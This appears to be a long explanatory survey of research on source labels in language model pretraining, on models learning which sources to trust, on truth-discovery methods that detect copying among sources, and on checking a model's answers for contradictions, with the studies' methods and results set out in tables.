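*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo). For the first 90 percent of pretraining, MeCo adds a line with the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model can use the label but does not have to predict it. The last 10 percent, the cooldown, omits the labels so that the model also works without them. Without the cooldown, a model trained with labels averaged 50.3 percent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when it received no labels, compared with 55.7 percent for a model with standard training.

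MeCo raised the average score at all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo scored 56.7 percent after 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. Each result comes from a single training run, though the researchers argue that repeated runs would differ little.

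One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. MeCo raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, but the standard model trained on more data reached 37.8 percent, so most of the gain looks like a general benefit of faster learning.

To find out how the addresses help the model, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, using the same string every time for a given site. The average was again 56.7 percent. Short topic labels written by another model gave 56.6 percent, and the ending of the address alone, such as "org", gave 56.2. The speed-up therefore doesn't depend on the words in the address, and seems to come mainly from grouping related documents.

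This test does not show whether the model learns anything about the quality of each group. Even a random string could become a sign of useful text if the documents labelled with it help to predict others. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the speed-up. They also suggest that labels could instead help the model organise what it learns without providing information about quality. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

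Later results are less consistent. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, adding full addresses, scores for educational quality, or labels for topic and format. They mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training instead of saving them for the end. Only full addresses sped up training. The model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's score at 100 billion. Their run of MeCo did no better than standard training, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software.

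A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), found that quality and topic labels can also help if they are detailed enough.

| Label before each document | Number of different labels | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Full web address | One per page | 47.7% |
| Quality score in tenths of a point | About 25 | 47.3% |
| Quality score in whole points | 3 | 46.6% |
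| Topic and format in a model's own words | No limit | 47.3% |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 576 | 46.7% |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 1 | 47.1% |

Labels for about 25 levels of quality had an effect, while labels for 576 combinations of topic and format had none, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Adding the same five tokens to every document also produced part of the gain, although those tokens contain no information about the source. Combining the address with the detailed quality score sped up early training but didn't improve the final result. All the differences are small, and Fan and colleagues write that they still don't clearly understand why labels work.

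### When labels make a model worse

In the first of these two studies, the model trained with addresses did clearly better than the standard model only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, it scored 46.9 percent and the standard model scored 46.7 percent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reported a more extreme version of this pattern in an artificial language and offered an explanation.

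The researchers generated strings of symbols with grammars, which are sets of rules for expanding one symbol into two or three others. Each string took five rounds of expansion, and each round used one of two sets of rules, which makes 32 possible grammars. A label showed which set was used in the first round, the first three or all five. The researchers trained models on these strings, half with the label and half with blanks in its place. They then gave each model the beginning of a string, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

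| Rounds revealed by the labels | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

As in the bridge example, a prediction without a label is an average over the labels that might apply:

P(next text | prompt) = sum over all labels of P(next text | prompt, label) × P(label | prompt)

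Training with labels makes the first factor easier to learn, since the model can learn each grammar separately. But the model becomes worse at the second factor, inferring the grammar from the prompt. After five symbols, a simple classifier could not identify the grammar from the activations of the models trained with three or five rounds revealed, though it did better with the model trained without labels. Most of the difference disappeared with prompts of 50 or 100 symbols, which contain more clues.

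All four models had almost the same average loss on unlabelled strings, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the failure. A web address reveals far less about a page than these labels revealed about a string, so real models are unlikely to fail this completely. Still, many factual questions are short and, like "When did the bridge open?", give few clues about whether the answer should come from a travel site or an engineer's office.

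### Steering with a label

Users can avoid this problem by supplying a label. Gao and colleagues put a suitable web address before each kind of test question, sometimes using an invented address such as factquizmaster.com. This raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 percent and the standard model's by 0.1 points. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7 percent with no address, 60.9 percent with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made toxic text less likely.

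Labels for topic and format turned out to be useful here even though they had not sped up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues also exaggerated a label's influence by adjusting the scores from which the model computes its probabilities:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary prediction with a label, and a higher value strengthens the label's effect. The researchers mostly used 1.5.

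A model could show these effects without ranking sources by reliability. Pages on a trivia site resemble quiz questions, so the address may help simply because it signals the right format. The site factquizmaster.com doesn't exist, so it had no record of accuracy. The user also still has to decide which source to name.

That is less of a problem when conflicting answers are each correct somewhere. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained models on English-language news, with each article preceded by its address, country and continent. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes census figures. In each of 1,700 cases, they asked the same question with two countries' labels, and the model succeeded if its ranking of the answers moved towards the locally correct one both times. Among models given these labels with the question, pretraining with labels raised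 the success rate from 6.0 to 7.8 percent at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4 to 24.1 percent at 3 billion.

The gain is modest, and the test measures whether models choose the right context rather than the true claim. The labels also didn't make up for missing text. When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, models predicted news from that continent less well, with or without labels.

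### Learning which source to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a source's past record affects how a model learns from it. The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string of letters as an alias. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about these people that used their aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Separate one-line definitions linked the aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which represented two sources.

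In the first round of training, definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. If an unreliable definition linked abc to Socrates, the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. Neither tag had any meaning beforehand, so the model could learn the difference only by comparing the definitions with the answers.

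The second round contained only definitions, with the same tags but new aliases and new people. Afterwards, the model answered questions better about people whose definitions had the reliable tag than about the others. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, without any method designed to do so.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant, over 20 runs with different aliases and tags. The gap between the tags widened when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. On that test, however, a third tag that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one, a result they could not explain. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the model learned to discount a bad source than that it learned to trust a good one, although the reliable tag did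 better when they merged the two rounds.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and it faded as the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment of the parameters) increased. The reason it faded is unclear, because larger batches also made the models worse at the whole task.

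Gradients, the parameter changes computed from each training example, may explain this result. After the first round, the gradients of reliably tagged definitions were closer in direction to those of the related questions, so learning one of these definitions was more likely to help the model answer the questions too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead interprets the result as the model inferring from its training data that a source is reliable and then drawing conclusions from what that source reports.

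A "reliable" source in this experiment is one that agrees with the rest of the training data. The researchers also varied how often each tag's definitions matched the answers. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable tag 5 percent, the model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's right ones. A good record can therefore make a source's occasional mistakes more influential. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in a similar way, because so much other text seems to support them.

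### Conflicting claims from labelled sources

Each new alias had only one definition, so the model never had to choose between rival accounts of the same person. Li and colleagues tested that choice by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on biographies that began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers fell into two groups, which always gave conflicting accounts of a person. For some people, the training data also included unsourced biographies that supported one group or the other. For the rest, it contained only the two conflicting accounts.

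For these remaining people, the model chose each group's version about half the time when the two groups had received equal support elsewhere. When one group had received more support, the model favoured that group's version here too, though nothing else in the data backed it. This preference grew over about ten passes through the data. It formed even when every biography cited the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The position of the name seemed to matter, since a model trained with the names at the end of the biographies did not learn to represent the two groups differently.

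Labels can therefore help a model settle a conflict between sources, but this model favoured the source that agreed with the majority on other subjects. If most of the unlabelled biographies had repeated false accounts, the same process would have favoured the wrong newspapers.

Slocum and colleagues marked bad sources more directly, by putting an explicit warning before their false documents that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Fine-tuning on these documents could still increase the model's belief in the claims, although the warning weakened the effect. When the researchers went further and trained the model to pretend that the documents were true, it did not come to believe the claims.

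These experiments all fine-tuned models on invented, disguised or deliberately false facts. By contrast, studies of whether labels speed up training or help steer models tested this directly in models pretrained on real web pages. None of the studies above pretrained a model on real documents labeled with their sources and then used independent evidence to check whether it chose correctly between conflicting claims. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of whether models disregard dubious sources, suggests that capable models pretrained with source labels could learn to do so. It describes the existing models of this kind as small proofs of concept without the later training that chatbots receive.

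Such a test would need better labels than web addresses, because most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found was on sites with no known link to the Chinese government or news media.

Models trained without source labels already favour some kinds of source when a prompt names them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation. Both facts in each pair were equally plausible, so these choices show which sources the models prefer, but not whether they can find the truth. A preference for governments would do little to protect against scripted news.

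Repeating a claim from a less credible source could make the models prefer it to a claim from a more credible one. Schuster and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the models' original preference for more credible sources.

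## Working out which sources copied from which

A source label can show that ten documents come from ten websites, but not whether nine of those sites copied the tenth and so added no evidence of their own. Copying can also spread false information quickly. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of United Airlines' "second bankruptcy". An old report about the airline's 2002 bankruptcy reappeared on a Florida newspaper's website and spread through Google News to Bloomberg, and the airline's share price fell from about $12.50 to $3.

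Database researchers worked on this problem well before chatbots became common. In truth discovery, a program compares conflicting claims from many sources and estimates which claims are true and how accurate each source is. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) added an estimate of which sources copied from others. The method needs only the claims themselves, so it doesn't require a record of where each source got its data.

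### Estimating accuracy and truth together

A simple vote picks the answer that most sources give. A better one gives accurate sources more weight. Suppose a source gives the true answer with probability A, and its errors fall evenly on n possible false answers. It then gives any particular false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. With A = 0.8 and n = 10, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.02, so the source is 40 times as likely to give the true answer as any particular false one. Its vote is worth the logarithm of that ratio:

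score = ln(nA/(1 − A)) = ln 40 ≈ 3.7

A source that is right 95 percent of the time scores 5.2, and one that is right half the time scores 2.3. For each answer, the program adds up the scores of the sources that give it, then picks the answer with the highest total.

The program works in rounds because it needs the true answers to measure the sources' accuracy, but also needs that accuracy to find the true answers. It starts by giving every source the same accuracy, such as 80 percent, and calculates how probable each answer is. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of that source's answers, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

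Suppose three websites give 1931 as the year the bridge opened, and two give the correct year, 1932. If all five are independent and 80 percent accurate, 1931 scores 11.1 and 1932 scores 7.4, so the program gives 1931 a probability of about 97.5 percent. But if two of the three sites copied the third and the program ignores the copies, the score for 1931 drops to 3.7 and the program chooses 1932.

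The actual method gives copies a small weight, because a copier may have supplied or checked some of its answers itself. If the program sets the probability of copying at 1 and assumes that copiers copy 80 percent of their answers, the two copies count as 0.2 and 0.04 of a vote. That raises the total for 1931 to 4.6, still well below 7.4.

### Why shared errors are evidence of copying

Two accurate sources agree on most questions without copying, because each question has only one true answer. They are much less likely to make the same mistake independently, because each question has many possible false answers. The table shows the probabilities for two sources that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, with ten possible false answers per question and a copier that copies 80 percent of its data.

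| Answers to one question | If the sources are independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the true answer | 64% | 76.8% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Both give the same false answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | Multiplied by about 40 |
| They give different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | Divided by 5 |

Suppose two guidebooks date the same ten bridges, and the chance that one copied the other is 20 percent before their dates are compared. If they agree on eight correct dates and differ on the other two, that chance falls to about 4 percent. If they instead give the same wrong dates for those two, it rises above 99.9 percent.

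To work out which of two sources copied from the other, the program compares the accuracy of the answers they share with the accuracy of everything each source publishes. If the shared answers are about as accurate as the first source's data overall, but much less accurate than the second's, the second source is more likely to have copied.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the full method with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 lists all five correctly. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3 and changed some entries.

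| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
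| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. The program first estimates source 1's accuracy at 52 percent and that of sources 3, 4 and 5 at 53 percent. But because it detects likely copying among those three, it gives their shared answers less weight, and source 1's estimate rises. By the fourth round, the program identifies all five employers correctly, including Carey's, which only source 1 had right. After eleven rounds, it estimates the sources' accuracy at 97, 61, 40, 40 and 21 percent. The true figures are 100, 60, 40, 40 and 20 percent.

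### Bookshops, share prices and flights

The researchers also tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote gave the correct author list for 71 percent of them. This rose to 79 percent when the method estimated each shop's accuracy, 83 percent when it detected copying instead, and 87 percent when it did both. Treating similar spellings as partial agreement brought it to 89 percent. The shops that others copied most were not especially reliable. A vote among the ten most copied was right only 58 percent of the time.

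In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on 55 websites that listed share data and 38 that listed flight times and gates. They manually identified the clearest cases of copying, using signs such as identical layouts or another site's logo. The table shows how often each method chose the right value on one day.

| Method | Share data | Flights |
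|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Most common value after removing known copies | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy and copying estimated from the data | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| The same method, given measured accuracy and known copies | 95.8% | 96.0% |

On flight data, copy detection removed more than half of the simple vote's errors. Over the whole month, it averaged 98.7 percent accuracy, compared with 88.7 percent for the vote. On stock data, it did worse than the vote because it counted numbers very close to the true value as errors and treated sites that reported the same ones as copiers. Removing known copies also helped less on stock data than on flight data. The stock sites in the largest linked group all used the same data company and were 92 percent accurate, while two of the larger groups of flight sites were only 71 and 53 percent accurate.

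For the last row, the researchers used the answer key to measure the sites' accuracy, so that row shows what better information could achieve. The answer keys also differ in quality. The flight key came from the airlines' own websites, but the share key was a vote among five financial sites that were also in the test, so the share percentages partly measure agreement with well-known sources.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

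Xin Luna Dong also led a team at Google that applied truth discovery to the whole web. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), 16 programs extracted 2.8 billion triples from web pages. The programs made many more mistakes than the pages did, so the team estimated separately whether a page made a claim and whether the claim was true. Otherwise, a page that correctly gave Barack Obama's nationality as American could lose trust because a program had misread the nationality as Kenyan.

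The system scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for trust. The researchers sampled 100 sites with scores above 0.9, checked ten facts from each, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the extracted facts were trivial, off-topic or misread, not because the sites were inaccurate. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

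This is good evidence that accuracy and popularity differ, and that a high trust score usually indicates an accurate site. But the researchers did not check a random sample of low-scoring sites, so the test doesn't show how often accurate sites get low scores. The system also treats every website as independent, because the team could not make copy detection work for billions of sources. A false claim copied across many sites could therefore raise all their trust scores.

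### Copied reports and language models

Few researchers have applied copy detection to the text that trains language models. The closest study, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), found that 18.9 percent of the articles in a sample of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample contained only about 28 percent of the collection.

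They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation, using false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. For the small model Llama 3.2, the figures were 6 and 71 percent. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference for these models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones. It had accepted 64 percent of the false claims after a single report without the note, so the note seems to have led it to reject the reports altogether rather than count them as one.

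In the next experiment, a small Qwen model kept training on claims from a stream of news, but only on those that a second model had accepted as a judge. The researchers inserted invented claims into real articles and had a language model rewrite some of the articles ten times. When the judge was phi4, it accepted 67 percent of the false claims in rewritten articles. This fell to 14 percent when a program grouped the copies and showed phi4 only one report from each group. The Qwen model then learned 26 percent of the false claims about invented people, down from 93 percent. The share of true claims accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points, but phi4 was already rejecting about half of them.

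The gain came from the judge, which accepted fewer false claims when the copies were removed from its input. Reducing repetition in the training data made little difference. In a simulation with no judge, the Qwen model learned 86 percent of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83 percent when it trained on each claim only once. The program identified copies by their wording and by shared names, numbers and quotations, whereas the bookshop method relied mainly on shared errors. Metales and colleagues suggest that future systems could also use shared errors.

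Researchers have also estimated source reliability for retrieval, but have paid little attention to copying. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) have a model answer test questions using each source separately, then alternate between estimating the sources' reliability and estimating the correct answers. Their system beat standard retrieval on artificial sources of mixed quality. Its voting formula doesn't discount copies, so ten sites that republished one article would each get a vote. Some newer work is at an early stage, such as *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tests ranking by source type on only 120 health documents.

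### When the wrong answer still wins

Copiers can avoid detection by changing what they copy. A program that compared wording found none of the 10,260 rewritten articles in the news experiment. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 99 percent of them, but this fell to 88 percent when the rewriting model also invented details. The same comparison identified only 17 percent of real articles based on the same source as another article, because reporters usually add names and figures of their own. Comparing whole articles can also easily miss short borrowed passages, like the official phrases that Waight and colleagues traced across Chinese websites.

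Copiers can hide a shared false date by adding other errors, but not by rewording. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of sources that tried to get one false answer accepted in place of the true one, against 25 other sources, only five of them independent. When the group's copiers copied everything, even 1,000 of them failed. When they copied half of their answers and chose the rest at random, a group of six succeeded. A group of four was enough when they copied 80 percent of the answers from a source that was right about everything else, because their mostly correct answers led the method to rate them as reliable.

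An accurate source can also lose influence by disagreeing with a false majority. If a source that is 95 percent accurate agrees with only half of the accepted answers, its score falls from 5.2 to 2.3. When the program accepts a group's copied errors as true, the copying also becomes harder to detect, because shared truths are only weak evidence of it. Two honest sources that agree on the real answer then appear to share an error, so the program may flag them as copiers instead. For this reason, the 2009 method checks for copying from the first round.

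In the flight data, 11 of the 14 methods that estimated the sites' accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a simple vote, and one was right only 70.8 percent of the time. Li and colleagues found that groups of inaccurate copiers had made each other look reliable and the accurate sites look unreliable. All 14 methods beat the vote when the researchers supplied the sites' measured accuracy.

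Copy detection, like extra training text, helps little when independent sources make the same mistake. If the three websites that date the bridge to 1931 each made the error separately, the score stays at 11.1 to 7.4, and further rounds will make the program give those sites more weight. In the news experiment, removing copies barely changed how often Phi4 accepted lies from two outlets that had coordinated without copying each other. It accepted 62 percent of these lies before the removal and 61 percent after.

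Li and colleagues examined 20 flight-data errors that remained after copy detection. They concluded that accurate information about the sites' reliability and copying would have corrected 12. In seven of the other eight, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and no more than three agreed with the airline.

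## Checking a model's answers against one another

Copy detection requires knowing which source made each claim, and a trained model's answers don't include that information. A developer can still ask the model many related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. If the model answers that a swallow is a bird and also that it is a fish, at least one answer is wrong, wherever the error came from. A program can then change one of the answers without retraining the model, but it needs some way to decide which.

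### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built a system that stores and revises a model's answers, recording the model's confidence in each. The model, Macaw, judged whether simple statements about 85 animals and plants, such as "a poodle is a dog", were true.

The researchers linked the statements with 2,612 rules. Of these, 1,836 were implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", which they selected by hand from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph of everyday facts. The other 776 excluded combinations, such as being both a dog and a bird. Each rule has a weight, and a program called a constraint solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total cost:

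cost = confidence in every answer changed + weight of every rule broken

Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule, such as "nothing is both a bird and a fish", is 2, and the model gives "a swallow is a bird" a confidence of 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" 0.6. The penalty is 2 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for dropping "bird" and 0.6 for dropping "fish", so the solver drops "fish". If the confidences were the other way round, it would drop "bird" and keep an answer that is consistent with the rule but false. Other answers can change the result, because dropping "bird" also means dropping any answer that implies it.

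| The model's answers about swallows | Cost of dropping "fish" | Cost of dropping "bird" | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (0.9), fish (0.6) | 0.6 | 0.9 | Bird |
| Bird (0.6), fish (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.6 | Fish |
| The same, plus songbird (0.7) | 0.9 | 1.3 | Bird, songbird |
| The same, plus has gills (0.7) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Fish, has gills |

The solver therefore works like a weighted vote among linked answers, which often helps. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, and the solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree" and several other answers. But the vote can also overturn correct answers. The solver reversed Macaw's answer that a rat is not a cat, because rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats.

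The system's second way to improve answers is what the researchers call feedback. Before asking a new question, it puts three stored answers about the same animal or plant in the prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The researchers tried choosing the three answers at random and choosing those most likely to conflict with a wrong reply.

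| Configuration | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Feedback, answers chosen at random | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Feedback, relevant answers | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Constraint solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Constraint solver and relevant feedback | 86.6% | 97.0% |

F1 combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers obey, counting only rules whose condition the model accepts. The two measures did not always rise together. Feedback using randomly chosen answers raised F1 by 8.5 points without making the answers more consistent. Choosing relevant answers instead added 8.7 points of consistency but only 1.7 points of F1.

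The solver improved accuracy so much partly because Macaw's mistakes were mostly false statements it accepted as true, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. Macaw accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. Nearly all the true answers were present and supported one another, so removing conflicts mostly removed falsehoods. A model whose false answers also supported one another would not benefit in the same way.

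The answer key also favoured the solver, because the researchers labelled only some of the facts by hand and used the rules to work out the rest. If a rule that birds can fly were applied to penguins, the key and the solver would both be wrong in the same way. The gain in accuracy is probably real, given errors as crude as the one about the poodle, but the test does not measure it against fully independent evidence.

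Feedback can spread mistakes too. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, adding that answer to the prompt made it deny that a poodle is a dog. Correct information from outside the model spreads in the same way. In a brief trial, a person corrected the wrong answers (six on average) stored after the first tenth of the questions. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points, on top of the gain from the corrected answers themselves.

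### Contradictions in dates and places

BeliefBank needed thousands of rules about animals and plants. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) relied mostly on the rule that if A came before B and B came before C, then A came before C. Lin, Tao and colleagues asked 12 models to compare the dates of every pair in sets of 20 artworks or historical figures, and the locations of every pair of US states and every pair in a set of 20 US cities.

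A program turned each answer into an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be put in a line with every arrow pointing forward. A cycle, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A, means the answers contradict one another. For places, the program drew one graph for east and west and another for north and south.

The inconsistency score measures how far a graph is from a consistent order:

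inconsistency = arrows that point backward ÷ number of pairs

Twenty items make 190 pairs, so GPT-4o's score of 4.2 percent for artworks means eight arrows pointed backward. Finding the order with the fewest backward arrows takes too long for large sets, so the program sorts the items by how many arrows point to each one, and the true minimum may be lower than the reported score. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "before" would score 100 percent. A model that reversed every date would score zero because its answers would still be consistent with one another.

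| Model | Artworks | Older historical figures | Recent figures | US cities, east–west | US cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.2% | 56.1% | 50.1% | 83.9% | 17.9% |
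| Qwen3 235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |

Llama 3 and Qwen2 did much worse on east and west than on north and south. Lin and colleagues found that many models misread negative longitudes. Longitudes in the United States are negative, and a place at −91° is west of one at −82°, but a model that ignores the minus signs puts it to the east. This systematic error shows up as inconsistency only because the models did not make it every time. A model that always ignored the signs would produce a mirror image of the country, with California east of New York, and its answers would contain no cycles.

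### Two ways to repair an ordering

Lin and colleagues tested two repair methods. The first starts from the model's answers, finds groups of items connected by cycles, orders the items in each group, and reverses the arrows that disagree with that order.

The second starts from a consistent order and fits it to the answers. It gives each item a position x on a line and calculates a penalty for every answer that item i comes before item j:

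penalty = max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)

Positions of 3 and 5 give a penalty of zero, while positions of 5 and 3 give a penalty of 3. The program gradually moves the items to reduce the total penalty. The resulting positions are always consistent, because numbers on a line cannot form a cycle. Inconsistency scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98, so the measure does not depend much on the method, although both methods could still produce the same wrong order.

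To see when repair recovers the truth, the researchers took the correct order of the US states, reversed some of the arrows at random and applied the second method. It recovered almost the whole order when few arrows were reversed. As the share of reversed arrows rose to 30 percent, the errors left after repair rose roughly in proportion.

Random errors are the easiest to repair, as in Krestnikov's experiments. But if the wrong arrows all came from ignoring minus signs and outnumbered the correct ones, repair would produce the mirror-image map.

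With real answers, the result depended on how good the original answers were. GPT-4o's repaired comparisons of the states produced a recognisable map of the country with some states out of place, while Qwen2's produced a nearly random scatter. Adding a few true facts worked better. A program needed the true answers to only 14 of 1,275 pairs to correct GPT-4o's east–west ordering of the states. It worked out another three from those and kept the model's answers to the rest.

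Teaching a model more facts did not make its comparisons consistent. Training Llama 3 on dates and coordinates raised its factual accuracy on the states from 27 to 96 percent, but its inconsistency score stayed at about 33 percent. Qwen2 also learned more facts, but its comparisons became less consistent.

### Noticing contradictions in a prompt

Models may also receive contradictory information in the prompt, for example in retrieved documents. Lin and colleagues tested this with made-up maps. They gave each place's position relative to the previous one, made the positions contradict each other, and asked for the direction from one place to another. They told the models to reply "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory. Over 380 questions, GPT-4o gave that reply 15 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58 percent, o1-mini 91 percent and o4-mini 99 percent.

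Part of the difference probably comes from how well the models can combine directions, because a model that can't work out where a place is will have trouble noticing that the directions put it in two different places. On similar maps without contradictions, GPT-4o had an error rate of more than 70 percent, compared with 3 percent or less for o4-mini.

The wording of the task also matters. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of rules such as "if X₀ then X₁" and asked whether the last item was true. Most models followed chains of up to 128 steps almost perfectly. Another test added a statement that contradicted the middle of a five-step chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. Models trained only to follow instructions scored close to zero on it, while models trained to reason before answering did better but were still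 unreliable.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Islam and colleagues did not tell the models what to answer when statements conflict. They point out that a model might therefore notice the conflict and still answer "True". That answer is defensible in classical logic, where contradictory premises imply every statement. The low scores are better evidence that these models rarely report a contradiction unprompted than that they can't detect one. The largest models tested had about 27 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the leading commercial models behave.

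### Checking a set of answers with a solver

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) describes a more recent system that applies BeliefBank's approach to larger models. The researchers wrote 390 short cases about matters such as schedules and access rights, each with several related questions. For each question, a model has to say whether a statement follows from the case, contradicts it, or can't be settled.

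The rules come from the case itself. After each answer, the model translates it into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether all the answers so far are consistent with one another and with the facts of the case. If they aren't, the solver identifies a group of answers that conflict, and the model revises the latest answer or, if necessary, withdraws an earlier one. If two attempts fail, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown". The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

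| Method | Correct answers | Sets of answers without a contradiction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.0 |
| Reasoning step by step | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Repair removed most of the contradictions but raised accuracy by only 5 points. The majority vote, which doesn't compare answers to different questions, was slightly more accurate but left far more contradictions. The same was true for the other four models on which the researchers compared all the methods.

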